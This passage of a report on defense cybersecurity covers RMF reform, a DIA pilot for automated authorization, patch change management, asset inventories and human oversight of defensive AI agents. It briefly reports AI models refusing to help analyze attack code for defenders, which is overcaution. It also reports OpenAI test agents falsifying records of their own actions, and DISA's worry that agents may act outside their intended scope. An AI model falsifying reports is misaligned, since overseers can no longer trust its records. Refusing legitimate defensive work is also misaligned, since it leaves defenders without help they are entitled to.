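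The American models that refused to help with that analysis were Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a model they can run on their own machines and test it before they need it. Agencies would have to run models on their own machines on JWICS anyway, because the network has no open connection to commercial AI services. They should still check in advance that the model will analyze attack code.

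Security organizations disagree about whether older tools would have caught the agents. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules watch for the kinds of behavior seen in the breach. The Cloud Security Alliance says traditional detection and response tools struggle against AI agents. Both could be right, since Hugging Face did receive alerts, but neither its staff nor its software connected them in time. Matching rules to an attack afterwards is also much easier than noticing the right alerts among thousands.

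### The Risk Management Framework and the DIA pilot

Mathew also wanted to automate the approval of new systems. Federal agencies follow the Risk Management Framework (RMF) to decide whether a computer system is safe enough to use. Staff rate how much harm a breach or failure would cause, then choose specific safeguards, called controls, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins. They choose from a government catalog of more than a thousand controls and refinements.

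Staff put the chosen controls in place and assessors check them. A senior manager, the authorizing official, then reads the evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An approval, called an authorization to operate, often lasts three years, and staff are supposed to keep monitoring the system during that time. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, asks AI projects who their authorizing official is as part of its self-assessment questions.

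Mathew argued that the RMF no longer helped people manage risk and had become a compliance exercise built, in Shrader's paraphrase, to check a thousand boxes. The paperwork mostly describes a system as it was when assessors examined it. A server that passed in March can have a dangerous flaw in April and still be authorized.

His department had reached the same view nearly a year earlier. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) criticized the RMF's "static checklists and manual processes" and announced a replacement. The new process has five phases, from design to operation, and automated monitoring begins when a system goes into use. The overhaul was still under way in June 2026, when Kirsten Davies, the department's CIO, said, "Compliance does not equal security," according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

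The criticism is fair, but the old framework already called for continuous monitoring, so agencies are partly at fault for how they applied it. The replacement could also turn into paperwork. A checklist has some value, because someone has to consider each safeguard and a named official is responsible for the decision.

The DIA's pilot is meant to show what could replace the paperwork. Besides scanning and patching systems, the platform documents "inherited controls", according to Shrader. These are safeguards a system gets from something it depends on. For example, 50 systems in one data center may all rely on its guards and backup power. Without automation, 50 teams may each have to describe those safeguards. If software keeps the record, one entry can serve all 50 systems, and a failure in a shared safeguard can immediately show up as a risk to each of them.

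Only Shrader's account mentions the pilot, and it includes no supplier or results. Kinney's remarks that month make the pilot a little harder to believe. He said in GovCIO Media's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve* that the DIA was still "laying the foundation and the pipes" to build agents, possibly within the next year. But he was talking about the agency's general AI platform, and Mathew's office could be trying a commercial product separately.

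DISA and other defense organizations asked companies in 2026 for ideas on automating authorizations, and AFCEA's booklet includes proposals from Booz Allen Hamilton, ServiceNow and several smaller companies. Given this indirect evidence, a DIA pilot of such a product would not be surprising. It is unknown how much the product patches without a person's approval.

The Internet Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, supports the move to continuous scanning. It argues that the newest AI models can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, so agencies can no longer safely rank flaws one at a time and leave the minor ones unfixed. It exaggerates when it says this "kills" such ranking, since staff still have to decide what to fix first, but scanning every few months looks increasingly inadequate.

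A platform that both patches systems and documents their security needs an independent check. If it wrongly registers a patch as successful, it will probably record the system as safe. OpenAI's test agents falsified some records of their own actions. A second scan was needed to show that the faulty vendor patch Mathew described at the conference had not fixed the flaw.

### Automating change management

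Cossa worried about what happens when software makes thousands of changes in a short time. Suppose a patching tool makes 2,000 changes in one night and a review board can consider 50 a week, so that reviewing them all would take 40 weeks. The agency loses the speed it bought the tool for if the board has to see each change first, but skipping that step may mean nobody knows what the tool has altered.

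One compromise would be for the board to approve a procedure for routine patches and review only unusual cases individually. Software could check which other systems depend on the one being patched, test the patch on a copy, and install it on ten machines. It could then monitor the telemetry for an hour before continuing the installation or restoring the old version.

The pause after the first ten machines is important because automation can spread a faulty fix as quickly as a good one. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent out a faulty update to its detection software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. The update was meant to improve defenses, but it did more immediate damage than most attacks do. An hour's delay would be worth accepting to avoid that on JWICS, though it may be too long if attackers are already using the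 flaw.

Good change records also reduce false alarms. A patching agent that logs in to hundreds of machines and replaces files behaves a lot like an intruder, so detection software needs a list of the changes the agency approved. Unreported changes by employees, which Cossa blamed for many of the agencies' problems, make false alarms harder to avoid.

### The machines nobody listed

Cossa called knowing what assets an agency has, and where they operate on the network, "one of the most fundamental questions" in security, GovCIO Media & Research reported. Suppose an agency has 10,000 machines but its inventory lists only 9,800. An automated tool patches every listed machine within an hour and reports complete success. However fast the tool is, the other 200 machines still have the flaw, and an attacker needs only one of them.

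Old equipment that no longer gets patches causes a similar problem even when it is on the list. In December, *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reported that defense leaders were still working to secure legacy hardware. The NGA is using microsegmentation, a finer form of segmentation that can limit the damage if an intruder takes over such a machine.

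An inventory can also list every machine but lack details about some of them. Brian Meyer of Axonius, which sells inventory software, told GovCIO Media & Research in a sponsored item that agencies need to find "unknown unknowns", including machines whose software or vulnerability data is incomplete. An agency can't tell whether a machine needs a patch if it doesn't know what software the machine runs.

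Cossa was right that automated patching can't succeed without a good inventory, but agencies shouldn't wait for a perfect one before they automate detection. An unlisted machine usually sends traffic, so telemetry can help find it. Basic precautions alone are also not enough against AI agents, as the Cloud Security Alliance argues. An agency could start by having software find machines, sort alerts and patch ordinary office computers, and let it change shared services only when the inventory is reliable.

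### Decisions left to people

Under such a scheme, people would still approve the rules that automatic defenses follow, changes to the defenses themselves, and any action that could disrupt many users, such as disconnecting an organization from JWICS. An authorizing official would still have to accept the risk of running a system, even if software kept the evidence up to date. Davies said in June that no AI agent could replace a well-trained cyber defender, according to GovCIO Media. The headline of Graham (2026), *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*, quoted her in September, but she also wanted to use the department's skilled people more effectively.

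The government has yet to settle many of the limits. According to AFCEA's booklet, DISA told companies before the June conference that the industry lacked mature standards for governing agents, and that its own defensive agents could introduce vulnerabilities, produce unreliable results or act outside their intended scope. The Internet Security Alliance complained in September that nobody had written rules of engagement for AI fighting AI to defend national systems. Such rules would have to cover, for example, whether a defensive agent may follow an intruder into another organization's server, which could itself be a break-in.

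The DIA may also be short of people who can review an agent's work. Mathew said that about 22% of its specialized network and software engineers had left, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Defense Intelligence Agency is fast-tracking data and AI modernization*, an article sponsored by the contractor GDIT. Those departures strengthen the case for automation but make it harder to supervise. The agency is sending employees to technology companies for six months at a time to build its expertise, which should help eventually but leaves it with fewer staff in the meantime.
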